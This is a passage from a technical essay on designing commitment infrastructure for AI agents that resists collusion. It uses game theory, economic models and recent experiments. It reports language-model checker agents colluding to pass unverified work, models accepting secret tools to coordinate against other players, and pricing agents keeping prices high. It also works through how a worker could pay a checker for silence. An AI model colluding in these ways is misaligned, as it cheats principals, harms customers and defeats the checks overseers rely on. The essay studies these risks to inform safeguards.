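# Designing commitment infrastructure for AI agents that resists collusion against principals and outsiders

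## What commitment infrastructure is and how one device serves both a joint project and a cartel

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with software around it, that plans and carries out tasks such as buying goods, booking travel or negotiating with a supplier. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. When agents of different principals deal with each other, both sides would gain from a joint plan, but each has reason to doubt that the other will stick to it. This is an old problem in trade and diplomacy. A *commitment* is an undertaking that an agent cannot drop without a penalty fixed in advance. *Commitment infrastructure* is the services that record, verify and enforce agents' commitments, and the *operator* runs those services and sets their rules.

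Commitment infrastructure is part of what Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call "agent infrastructure", the technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside agents and shape how they deal with the world. They compare it to traffic lights, which improve road safety by changing the road rather than the driver. Some of this infrastructure ties actions to a responsible person, some helps to undo harm, and some governs how agents interact. Commitment devices belong to the last group, along with communication protocols and oversight layers. Chan and colleagues see two main uses for them. Agents could pool money for a project through an assurance contract, in which pledges bind only if enough others pledge (as on Kickstarter), or they could agree to hold back from a risky activity as long as everyone else does. They also warn that better cooperation among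 agents can harm people outside the group.

Those people are the *outsiders*, meaning anyone a commitment affects who is neither a party to it nor the principal of a party. *Collusion* is cooperation between agents that benefits them or their principals by harming a principal or outsiders in a way the rules are meant to prevent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count collusion as one of three ways groups of agents fail. The other two are failures to cooperate when cooperation would be welcome. They observe that classic definitions of collusion include secrecy and usually a broken law or rule. AI collusion may not fit those definitions, they note, because it can be hard to ascribe intent to a pricing program and existing laws may not cover it. The definition here doesn't require secrecy, so it includes a price-fixing deal on a public ledger.

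They list commitment separately, among the risk factors, and call the ability to commit "dual-use". It lets agents make good deals they would otherwise miss, but it also lets them make credible threats, lock themselves into mistakes, or, as in collusion, shift burdens onto others.

### Four devices, and what each can observe

A commitment device normally sits outside the agent because, as Chan and colleagues point out, if the commitment were built into the agent's own weights, its user could shut the agent down. Someone or something else therefore has to enforce the commitment, and it can enforce only what it can observe.

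In *escrow*, a third party holds money or goods and releases them when a condition is met. The holder enforces the agreement, but it controls only what the parties have handed over and has only the evidence that reaches it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes an elaborate version in which the holder is a sealed computing environment, the Airlock, and the hired agent runs inside it. In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. The Airlock holds the passport and a fee of 300 euros. Before each booking or payment, the hired agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that the action respects the contract, which caps spending at 2,000 euros, excludes hotels rated below 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. Once the agent proves that the nights are booked and the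 visa granted, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa, or thirty days pass, the family gets its money back.

The Airlock monitors every action the agent takes through the contract's tools, but it cannot observe the hotel itself. An AI model that both sides chose at signing scores the hotel's quality, and everyone has agreed to treat that score as the truth. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms. It also cannot repair an agreement whose terms are precise but harmful.

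A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The network enforces the contract by running its code. The code can use only what the ledger contains, which covers payments in digital tokens very well but hardly covers the state of a building. Chan and colleagues point out that a smart contract is no use for an agreement about a building without a reliable digital link to the building.

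A *mediator* is a third party to which players may delegate their decisions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies mediators with a published plan. The mediator sees who has delegated, then moves for those players as the plan specifies for that case. Enforcement is automatic because the mediator makes the moves itself. It needs no money or evidence about past conduct, but the mediator must control the action in question, which is easy for a navigation service but not for a roofing job.

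A *legally enforceable agreement* relies on a court, which acts after a breach and usually awards compensation. Courts are slow, but they can consider anything the parties can prove, including facts that no ledger records. The law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person, so liability for its breach falls on the people or companies behind it. Ciliberto and colleagues add that a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care. Legal enforcement still matters because the principal does have a reason to care.

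Whichever device the parties pick, the enforcer needs a way to determine what they agreed. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built two methods into a board game in which language-model agents need each other's coloured chips to cross the board. In the first, a judge model turns the negotiation into a structured record ("when this player enters this tile, that player pays one red chip"), both agents accept the record, and code executes it. In the second, the judge model keeps the whole conversation and decides at every turn whether the deal covers the proposed move. Code is predictable but can't account for anything the record leaves out, while a judge model can use context but may misinterpret it.

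The operator's power to intervene also varies between systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The operator of a shared marketplace can refuse a contract or expel a member. A public blockchain has no such operator, so safeguards that depend on one can't work there.

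### Why promises are not enough

Take two firms, A and B, whose agents have settled on a weekly plan. Each agent can keep to the plan or depart from it. The firms' payoffs, in thousands of dollars a week with A's first, are these:

| | B keeps | B departs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A departs** | 12, 2 | 6, 6 |

Suppose A's agent cares only about A's payoff. If B keeps, A gets 12 by departing and 10 by keeping. If B departs, A gets 6 by departing and 2 by keeping. Departing is better for A either way, and B's agent faces the same payoffs, so both depart. The firms then earn 12 between them when they could have had 20. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it requires no malice or stupidity. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot games of this type, much as the theory predicts.

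Promises do not help, because they change none of the eight numbers. Economists call such promises cheap talk. Wyse and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for AI agents than for people, since anyone can create or delete an agent, and the agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. The problem is also worse when one side pays before the other delivers (the "hold-up problem"), as when a customer pays for a house that the builder will finish next year.

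Repetition can partly replace a commitment device. Suppose both agents keep the agreement until one departs from it, and then both depart in every later week. A departer gains 2 now and loses 4 in every later week, so keeping is at least as good as departing whenever the chance of another week is at least one third. Two firms that meet every week for years and can see what the other did may therefore need no device, whether they are honest partners or a cartel. Devices are useful where partners are new, where an agent may vanish, or where partners learn of a departure late.

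Now add a contract with one clause: if one firm departs and the other keeps, the departer pays the keeper 5. Such a payment, which a contract triggers when a stated condition is met, is a *transfer*. The firms could implement it with escrow by depositing 5 each at the start of the week. The payoffs become:

| | B keeps | B departs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 10, 10 | 7, 7 |
| **A departs** | 7, 7 | 6, 6 |

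If B keeps, A's agent now gets 10 for keeping and 7 for departing. If B departs, A's agent gets 7 for keeping and 6 for departing. Keeping is therefore better whatever B does. Any transfer above 4 has this effect. With a transfer of 3, keeping would be better only if the other agent also kept, so both could still get stuck departing. With a transfer of 5, both agents keep, and neither has to pay it.

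A mediator can reach the same result without a deposit. It publishes a plan to keep for both firms if both delegate, and to depart for a firm that delegates alone. An agent that delegates then gets 10 if the other also delegates, and otherwise does at least as well as it could have done on its own.

### One matrix, two contracts

Nothing so far says what "keeping" means. Here are two possibilities.

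In the first case, the firms share a depot, and keeping the agreement means paying for the depot's upkeep. A firm that skips its payment saves money and can still use the depot. When both firms pay, other hauliers who cross the yard also gain 2 a week.

In the other case, the firms sell the same service to the same customers, and keeping the commitment means charging a high price. A firm that undercuts takes business from the other, which explains the payoffs of 12 and 2. When both firms keep the price high, customers lose 12 a week. This is more than the firms gain, because some customers stop buying and neither side benefits from those lost sales.

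| Compared with both departing | The two firms | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared depot | +8 | +2 | +10 |
| Price floor | +8 | −12 | −4 |

The first column is identical, and so is the contract. In code, the contract might transfer 5 from a party whose flag is 0 to one whose flag is 1. A device that has access only to the parties' payoffs, or only to flags that the parties define themselves, cannot distinguish the depot from the price floor, so it will enforce both equally well. Making the device more reliable does not help, because it also makes the cartel more reliable.

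A court asked to enforce these contracts would find out what the flags stand for and refuse to enforce the price floor. Cartels have therefore had to police themselves, and their members' temptation to undercut each other has been one of the public's better protections. Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, shows how that protection could be lost. In one scenario, five companies divide a market and use smart contracts to stop each other from selling outside their own territories. Schrepel also quotes the economist Hitoshi Matsushima's remark that a blockchain lets agents carry out agreements "regardless of their legality". The scenarios are hypothetical, so they show that this kind of collusion is possible but not how common it is.

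Such devices can promote competition as well as help cartels. In Cong and He's (2018) model, from *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, smart contracts reduce the disadvantage of not knowing whom one is dealing with, so new firms can enter and customers gain from the competition. But keeping a common ledger also spreads information among the firms, which can make collusion easier to sustain. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, likewise notes that credible commitment can stabilise deals that benefit both sides and can also make threats more efficient.

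A contract can also harm one of the principals. Suppose A's agent has learned to value closing deals more than A's profit, and accepts a depot contract under which both firms keep and A pays B an extra 5 every week. A ends up with 5 and B with 15. The total is still 20, so the contract looks as good as before if judged by the total, but A would have earned 6 without a contract. If A has not seen or authorised the deal, it is a *side contract*. Somebody can detect this harm by comparing A's 5 with the 6 it could have had, whereas the harm to customers does not appear in the parties' payoffs.

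### The formal-contracting theorem

The example is no fluke of the numbers. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, proved a general result about what binding transfers do for self-interested agents. Their setting is a Markov game, in which several players act step by step in a changing environment. When the environment is in state $s$ and the players take the joint action $a$, player $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$. A contract $\theta$ adds a transfer $\theta_i(s,a)$ to each player's reward, and the transfers cancel out:

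$$\sum_i \theta_i(s,a) = 0.$$

A contract redistributes reward among the players without creating any. Before play starts, one player proposes a contract from the *contract space* $\Theta$, the set of all commitments the infrastructure will accept and enforce. If the others accept, each player $i$ receives reward $r_i + \theta_i$. If not, they play the original game.

The theorem is that if all players fully observe states and actions, and $\Theta$ is rich enough, *every* subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises the players' joint reward, the expected total of $\sum_i r_i$ over the whole game. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing course at any point, including points that play never reaches, such as the moment after a surprising proposal.

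The proof uses a bargaining argument that is easiest to see with two players. Let $W^*$ be the highest joint reward the players could reach, and $v$ what the responder gets by rejecting the contract. Suppose there were an equilibrium with a lower joint reward $W$. The responder never accepts less than $v$, so the proposer gets at most $W - v$. But in a rich contract space, the proposer could instead offer a contract that prescribes the plan yielding $W^*$, fines any departure by more than the departer could gain, and leaves the responder with $v$ plus some tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The responder would accept, and the proposer would keep $W^* - v - \varepsilon$, which is more than $W - v$ if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $W^* - W$. The proposer would therefore gain by changing the offer, which contradicts the assumption that the original outcome was an equilibrium.

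In the running example $W^*$ is 20 and $v$ is 6, which leaves 14 for the proposer and 6 for the other firm. The 5-for-departing contract splits the total evenly, so a proposer with all the bargaining power would add a clause under which the other firm pays it 4 a week while both keep. The theorem guarantees a large total but not a fair division, and Tewolde and colleagues count this inequality among its drawbacks.

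The result also depends on how the contract is agreed. When Tewolde and colleagues let every agent propose a contract and vote, they proved that full cooperation *can* be an equilibrium, but so is the outcome in which everyone rejects the contract and defects. They also cite Jackson and Wilkie's result that one-sided promises of payment, which take effect without the other player's consent, do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. An operator who wants the strong version of the theorem therefore has to choose the negotiation protocol carefully. Full observation is also a demanding condition, but part of the result holds without it. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) shows that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare even when players see only part of what is happening.

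"Welfare" in that sentence, like "socially optimal" in the same paper, means the sum of the players' payoffs. Leaving out outsiders hardly matters for the depot, because they gain too. It is decisive for the price floor, where the sum is $r_A + r_B$ and omits the customers' 12. The theorem therefore picks out the price floor just as it picks out upkeep of the depot, so it applies to cartels as much as to joint projects.

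If customers were also players in the game, no equilibrium could include the price floor. The three groups together would get 20 − 12 = 8 with the floor and 12 under competition, and customers would rather pay the firms something over 8 to compete than lose 12. But customers are many and scattered, and most of them will never learn that a contract was being considered. The principals' interests can also be left out, because the theorem takes each player's reward as given. If an agent pursues something other than its principal's interest, the contract maximises the agents' joint reward rather than the firms'.

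### Five safeguards, in working order

An operator could avoid all this by enforcing nothing, but it would lose the depot along with the cartel. It could instead add checks that use information the payoffs do not contain. Hammond and colleagues propose rules on which kinds of commitment to permit, humans in the loop, monitoring that respects privacy, and ways to renegotiate. Reid and colleagues list principal approval and cancellation windows alongside smart contracts. The operator also has to check each contract for harm to outsiders before it takes effect, because the price floor could pass all the other checks with the full consent of both firms.

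The infrastructure first checks whether a proposed commitment falls within the contract space, the set of commitments it is permitted to enforce. For example, a marketplace might accept escrow for deliveries but reject any contract whose transfers depend on a selling price. If the proposal is within the space, it needs the principals' approval, given either directly or through a *mandate*, a signed, machine-readable statement of what a principal has authorised its agent to agree to. Firm A could stop the deal that leaves it with 5 at this stage. Next, *screening* for third-party harm has to establish what "keeping" means and who else it affects. Once the commitment is in force, logging gives regulators a record they can use to justify sanctions if the screening was wrong or the parties lied during it. Finally, renegotiability lets the parties change or end the commitment by agreement, which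 matters when a mandate was mistaken or the cost of maintaining the depot has changed.

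## Deciding which kinds of collusion to guard against

No single safeguard catches every bad deal, so a designer has to start by listing who might collude against whom. Four main cases arise when agents trade, check each other's work and set prices.

| Who colludes | Who loses | A typical deal |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer's agent and a seller's agent | The buyer | The buyer's agent accepts a high price and gets a favour in return |
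| A worker agent and the agent that checks it | The principal who relies on the check | The checker passes bad work or keeps quiet about a saving |
| Competing sellers | Customers | Everyone charges a high price, or each seller keeps to its own territory |
| Competing buyers | Suppliers | Nobody pays more than an agreed price |

A principal whose agents are cheating it can change their rewards, read their messages or replace them. Customers and suppliers usually can't do any of these things.

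Lawyers and economists also separate explicit collusion from tacit collusion, according to whether the parties communicate. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will apply well to agents whose communication may look very different from ours. A more practical test for an operator is whether the agents need the infrastructure to enforce their deal. An operator can refuse to enforce a price agreement, but that will not stop two sellers from watching and matching each other's prices.

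### When a worker can buy its checker

Jean Tirole set out economists' standard model of the worker and the checker in a working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), and published it in 1986. The model has a principal, a worker (Tirole's "agent") and a supervisor. The principal cannot observe the worker's effort. The supervisor has some information about it and reports to the principal, but may not do so truthfully. In Tirole's example, the worker makes parts, and the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty.

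If the principal can see every payment between the worker and the supervisor, it can get honest reports by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, so that the supervisor gains nothing by lying. It then pays the worker less when the report is bad. If payments can be hidden, the worker and supervisor can agree to send whatever report brings in the most money and split the proceeds. Tirole shows that when the principal observes only delivery, the supervisor becomes useless and the principal would not hire one. A side contract has the same effect if the worker and supervisor sign it after the principal has fixed its own terms.

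The cost of making a hidden payment affects how much the principal must offer to prevent collusion. Suppose a repair costs 100 less than the price allowed for, and the worker agent can keep the 100 unless the checker reports it. The checker has proof of the saving, which it can suppress but not forge. The worker would pay up to 100 for silence. If 40% of any side payment is lost in transfer, the checker receives at most 60, so the principal can get a truthful report by offering at least 60 for the proof. If it offers 60, it recovers 100 and keeps 40 after paying the checker.

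In general, let $\Delta$ be the amount the worker can hide, $k$ the share of a side payment that reaches the checker, and $w$ the principal's reward for proof. The checker reports truthfully if

$$w \ge k\Delta.$$

The *collusion-proofness condition* requires that telling the truth pay the checker at least as much as the best bribe. Reliable escrow raises $k$ from 0.6 to 1. The worker deposits 100, and the escrow releases it to the checker if no report arrives by the end of the month. The principal must now offer the checker 100 to recover 100. Since the checker also costs something to run, the principal would do better without it.

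The result is better for the principal if the worker decides whether there is anything to hide, for example by choosing whether to pad a bill. A reward of 100 then deters the padding, so the principal rarely has to pay it, whereas the principal pays every time if the saving comes from luck.

A bribe could lose 40% of its value if it is paid as a favour, because a favour can easily be worth less to the receiver than what the giver gives up to provide it. Tirole expected most hidden payments to be favours rather than money. The two parties also have to trust each other, since either could take the benefit and not do its part. The fixed rate of loss comes from a model that Tirole published in 1992. In his 1986 model, the principal's cost arises because the supervisor dislikes risk, and a reward that depends on what the supervisor finds makes its income uncertain. *Transaction Costs of Collusion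 and Organizational Design* (2004) connects the two models and finds that the loss depends on the size of the stake, so a flat 40% is a simplification.

Good commitment infrastructure removes the need for parties to trust each other. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their sealed environment upholds a contract's constraints even if the agent inside it is malicious. A client hiring an unknown agent wants this guarantee, but so would a worker paying for silence, if the system accepted such a contract.

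Tirole's analysis suggests three ways for the principal to limit collusion. It can insist on seeing every contract between its worker and its checker, which makes collusion cheaper to prevent. It can tie the checker's pay to a result that nobody can fake, such as whether the repaired roof leaks next winter. It can also break up long relationships, because they help coalitions hold together. Tirole gives this as a reason for using outside consultants and moving civil servants between posts.

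Rewarding a supervisor for proof may not be enough if the supervisor never looks for it. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) also consider a deal in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore this danger when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Supervision by AI agents that read logs will often meet that condition. Where checking means sending someone to the site, the principal also needs evidence that the check took place.

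Smart contracts can also reward agents for reporting collusion, as *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes for robots and other physical agents. The reward exceeds the most an agent could gain by colluding, which is the condition above with $k$ equal to 1. Such a large reward could tempt agents to make false reports, but the scheme accepts a report only if the accused agents' later actions fit the reported pattern. The proof that agents gain more by reporting assumes they are rational, and the proof that the reward reaches the right agent assumes a secure blockchain.

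### Language-model agents as checkers

Tirole's supervisor weighs one payment against another. In an experiment on pairs of language-model agents that check each other's work, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that the agents don't always behave that way.

Each agent tests a short program for bugs, then accepts or rejects its partner's conclusion. The rules allow an agent to accept only after seeing the partner's complete log. But the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and the agents can exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so they must reject to obey the rule. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict on the partner's work is correct, and accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both accepted.

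None of the unrewarded pairs colluded. For each of three models, Cahyono took 15 rewarded pairs that had already colluded twice and restarted each pair from the same saved point under different conditions.

| Share of later episodes in which both agents accepted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
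| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both agents lose their memory and the reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty result is weak evidence against incentive pay. A 10-point penalty only cancels the 10-point reward for correctly accepting good work, so the agents had little to gain by going back to rejection. Incentives are a harder explanation for why so many carried on after learning that the reward had stopped. Their record of past episodes sustained the habit.

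This complicates the advice to break up long relationships. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy after the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected, so the pair no longer colluded. The old agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. When the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one new agent returned to collusion within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time in both conditions. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

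The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Once the channel could carry complete logs, agents with a history of collusion accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Designers should therefore establish whether an honest checker could comply with a rule before deciding how to punish violations.

An operator can draw only limited conclusions from the experiment, because Cahyono selected pairs that had already colluded, and accepting a partner's summary when the full log won't fit is a mild offence compared with taking a bribe. Only 9 of the 45 pairs began with an explicit agreement. The others drifted into collusion when an agent privately relaxed the rule, so a registry of side contracts would not record them.

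An agent may also be offered help with colluding. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had agents play a four-player bluffing game and a game about harvesting a shared resource. They offered the agents a tool that would let two players secretly coordinate against the others, through either a private message channel or private strategic advice. In the basic version, the offer described the tool as secret and unfair. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

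Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused both every time. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools neutrally, without the words about unfairness. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the advice 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutrally worded offer.

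Real side contracts are unlikely to be labelled unfair. A kickback might be called a "loyalty rebate" and a market-sharing deal a "service-area agreement". An operator therefore can't rely on a model to refuse such contracts, even if it refused every openly unfair offer in testing.

Requiring both partners to consent helped. GPT-4.1 accepted every openly unfair offer, but it most often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused. Only 30% of GPT-4.1's offers of the channel and 3% of its offers of advice led to a working alliance. Goals also mattered, at least for some models. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the advice fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. Because these were games among competitors, they are better evidence of whether models will collude against other players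 than of whether they will cheat their own principals.

### High prices without a contract

Most evidence on harm to outsiders comes from simulated markets in which agents cannot make binding commitments. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied language-model sellers that could message each other while trading with language-model buyers. Using different models for the sellers did not always make them less prone to collude.

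*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers more systematically. Its agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, repeatedly set prices without knowing how demand worked. "Patient" agents were told to maximise profit over a long period, while "myopic" agents pursued immediate profit. The researchers compared the final prices with those of a competitive market.

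| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |

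Collusion faded when there were many sellers, when some were impatient, or when a seller could not see what its rivals had charged. When a language model was paired with a Q-learner, a simpler program that learns by trial and error which price earns the most, the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation, and the pair never settled into sustained collusion. Pairing language models of different sizes did not prevent collusion, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Groups of three sellers charged more than pairs did, so prices do not fall steadily as competitors are added.

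These are measurements of prices. Keppo and colleagues argue that prices are what matters, since customers pay them whatever the agents' reasoning. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that a high price can have different causes. Cartel members keep the price high because they expect punishment if they cut it, but a seller may also overcharge because it has misread the market or follows a fixed rule that ignores its rivals.

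To tell these apart, Tran and Yu copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced seller drops to 1.63. If its rival also drops to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the full cut. Even an honest competitor would match part of the cut, so the test checks whether the rival responds more strongly than that and whether the seller that cut its price ends up worse off.

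Only one of nine language-model agents that set prices from a prompt alone punished the cheater. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. This complicates the finding by Keppo and colleagues that their patient agents said they kept prices high to avoid destructive price wars. Those explanations may be sincere in some sense and still be weak evidence of what would happen after a price cut.

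Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. When trained against a rival that copied its last price, it kept prices high but never punished a rival. When trained against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match price cuts. Two copies of either version earned cartel profits when paired, but only the second version could enforce them, and only in four of nine training runs. No language model discovered on its own the costly price war that would have deterred the cheater.

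A competition authority that wants to know whether customers are overpaying should look at prices, but an operator should focus more on punishment, because it sells enforcement. Most of the high prices in Tran and Yu's study were not backed by punishment, and a seller who undercut the others would often have profited.

There is much less research on buyers who collude against suppliers. Tran and Yu's trading game is perhaps the closest example. In it, traders with private information can earn more by jointly holding back their orders. The prompted agents rarely punished a trader who failed to hold back.

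### What a binding contract would add

A binding contract could replace each of the things that tacit collusion seems to lack. Take patience first. Without a contract, the price floor holds only if the chance $\delta$ of another week is at least one third. If a contract makes a firm that undercuts alone pay its rival $T$, with $T$ no more than 2, the condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{2-T}{6-T}.$$

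With $T=1$ the required chance falls to one fifth. With $T=2$ it falls to zero, so a firm that cares only about this week will hold the price if it expects its rival to do so.

The number of sellers also matters less with a contract. Suppose $n$ sellers share a monopoly profit of 20 a week, and a seller who undercuts the rest briefly takes all of it. Undercutting gains $20 - 20/n$, which is 10 with two sellers and 16 with five. Without a contract, the chance of another week needed to sustain collusion therefore rises from one half to four fifths. With a contract, the sellers just need a larger deposit. All of them have to sign, since an outsider could undercut the whole group, and the contract needs a reliable record of prices. But an assurance contract would at least remove the fear of being the only seller to commit.

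The agents also wouldn't have to learn to punish a cheater with a price war, because the contract would take the cheater's deposit. A commitment device could therefore make the greatest difference in the markets where the results look reassuring, those with five sellers or with impatient ones. An operator shouldn't relax its rules for a market merely because tacit collusion fails there.

Sellers can also commit by locking in a pricing program that their rivals can read. *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) showed that this can raise prices without a penalty clause. In a simple example, two firms sell for two days. Each earns 2 a day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low price. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

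Firm 1 locks in a program that charges the low price on the first day and then copies whatever firm 2 charged. There is a probability $\mu$ that firm 1 gets to change the program before the second day. Firm 2 reads the program and compares its options:

- If it starts low, it earns 1 on the first day. On the second it earns 1 if the program is unchanged and at most 3 otherwise. Its total is at most $1+(1-\mu)+3\mu = 2+2\mu$.
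- If it starts high, it earns nothing on the first day. On the second it can undercut the copied high price and earn 3, or at least 1 if firm 1 has changed the program. Its total is at least $3(1-\mu)+\mu = 3-2\mu$.

Starting high is better whenever $\mu$ is below one quarter. Firm 1 then earns at least 3 over the two days, compared with 2 under competition. Its offer to follow its rival upwards is credible because it cannot withdraw the offer.

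In Salcedo's full model, two identical firms can read each other's programs and revise their own at random moments. If customers arrive often and revisions are rare enough, then in every equilibrium the firms' joint profits almost certainly end up close to a monopolist's once both have had a chance to revise.

Salcedo's main result concerns the limit in which firms give almost no weight to anything after the next revision. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume revisions are that rare. At an interest rate of 5% a year, firms would have to revise only about once in 20 years even to give equal weight to the time before and after the next revision. With five revisions a year, nearly all the weight falls on the time after the next revision, and monopoly pricing is no longer inevitable.

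Collusion still arises in Lamba and Zhuk's own model, though. They assume that programs respond quickly to a rival's price and that a firm revising its program considers only the rival's current program. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns roughly a monopolist's profit or more. This holds even when revisions are frequent, so shortening the lock-in period would not be enough to prevent collusion. Like Salcedo's, this result is for two sellers.

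These models are hard to apply to ordinary markets because a firm can hide its program. A public smart contract is easy to inspect, and its author can make it impossible to change before a given date. Commitment infrastructure could therefore create the conditions that critics of Salcedo's model find implausible.

In Cong and He's model, blockchains help sellers collude by giving them information rather than by making their promises binding. Customers arrive at random, and a seller normally sees only its own sales. After a bad week, it can't tell whether a rival undercut it or demand was low, so it doesn't know whether to retaliate. Sellers who help maintain a shared ledger can see more of the market's activity, which makes undercutting easier to detect. The result depends on the same firms meeting repeatedly and on sellers having access to the information that record-keepers receive. Cong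 and He therefore suggest separating record-keepers from users. Keppo and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since limiting one seller's data cut the price rise from 22% to 7%.

### Collusion through commitment devices

The theory gives good reason to worry, but the experiments described so far involve no binding contracts. Cahyono's agents could agree to waive a rule but could just as easily change their minds. The agents in Zeng and Rudzicz's games could coordinate in secret but had no way to enforce a partner's promises. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown language-model agents using enforceable contracts or side payments to form a cartel. Wyse and colleagues gave agents enforceable contracts, but they were testing whether players could help each other across a board, and the game had no customers to exploit.

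Some evidence suggests that enforcement would matter. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts and then carried them out over time. They broke the contracts when it was convenient, and the paper concludes that such agents will need real institutional incentives to comply. A cartel agreement between the same agents would presumably be just as fragile without a device to enforce it.

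The agents were also poor negotiators. They got less value from their contracts than a simple rule for making concessions did, and they failed to provide for contingencies. Wyse and colleagues likewise found that agents did badly when the players' positions were unequal. Since real competitors are rarely equal and would have to agree on how to divide the gains, bad bargaining may partly protect customers for now. Relying on that protection in a safety case would be unwise because the models are improving quickly.

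A proper test would need sellers that compete when they have no contract, which is hard to arrange. Cahyono tried two market games and abandoned both because fresh agents did not start out competitive, so lasting collusion could not be distinguished from habit. With a suitable market, researchers could add an escrow service and see whether prices rise. They could then force one seller to cut its price, as Tran and Yu did, to check whether the contract is what keeps the others' prices high.

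Binding payments already harm third parties on blockchains, although the programs involved are mostly conventional trading bots rather than AI agents. A submitted trade often waits in public view until a block producer decides the order in which trades take effect. A bot that spots a large purchase can buy first, let the purchase push the price up, and sell immediately afterwards. The customer pays more and the bot keeps the difference. To get this order, the bot offers the block producer a payment that goes through only if the block places the bot's two trades on either side of the customer's, so neither party has to trust the other.

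This is one source of what blockchain researchers call maximal extractable value, the profit available to whoever controls the order of transactions. The incentives range from millions to billions of dollars. As in Tirole's problem, the customer relies on the block producer for a service, and somebody else pays the producer to perform it badly. This practice also shows that conditional payments can support such a trade on a large scale between parties with no long relationship.

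A deal between a trading bot and a block producer over the order of trades may not count as collusion. Many blockchains let the producer order trades however it likes, so the deal may break no rule. The designer therefore has to list which deals the system forbids between each pair of possible colluders.

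## Limiting which commitments agents may make

An operator can rule out many bad deals by deciding in advance what kinds of contract its system will enforce. It can limit how much a contract pays, which facts the payments depend on, who may sign and how long the contract lasts. These rules are easy to apply, and the parties can predict which contracts they will allow. But because the rules don't depend on a deal's purpose, each one blocks some honest contracts and lets some harmful ones through.

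### A cap on transfers

Penalties keep the members of a cartel from breaking their agreement, so an obvious idea is to cap them. In the earlier example, two firms earn 10 each if both keep their agreement and 6 each if both break it. If only one firm breaks it, that firm earns 12 and the other earns 2, but their contract requires the firm that broke it to pay the other $T$.

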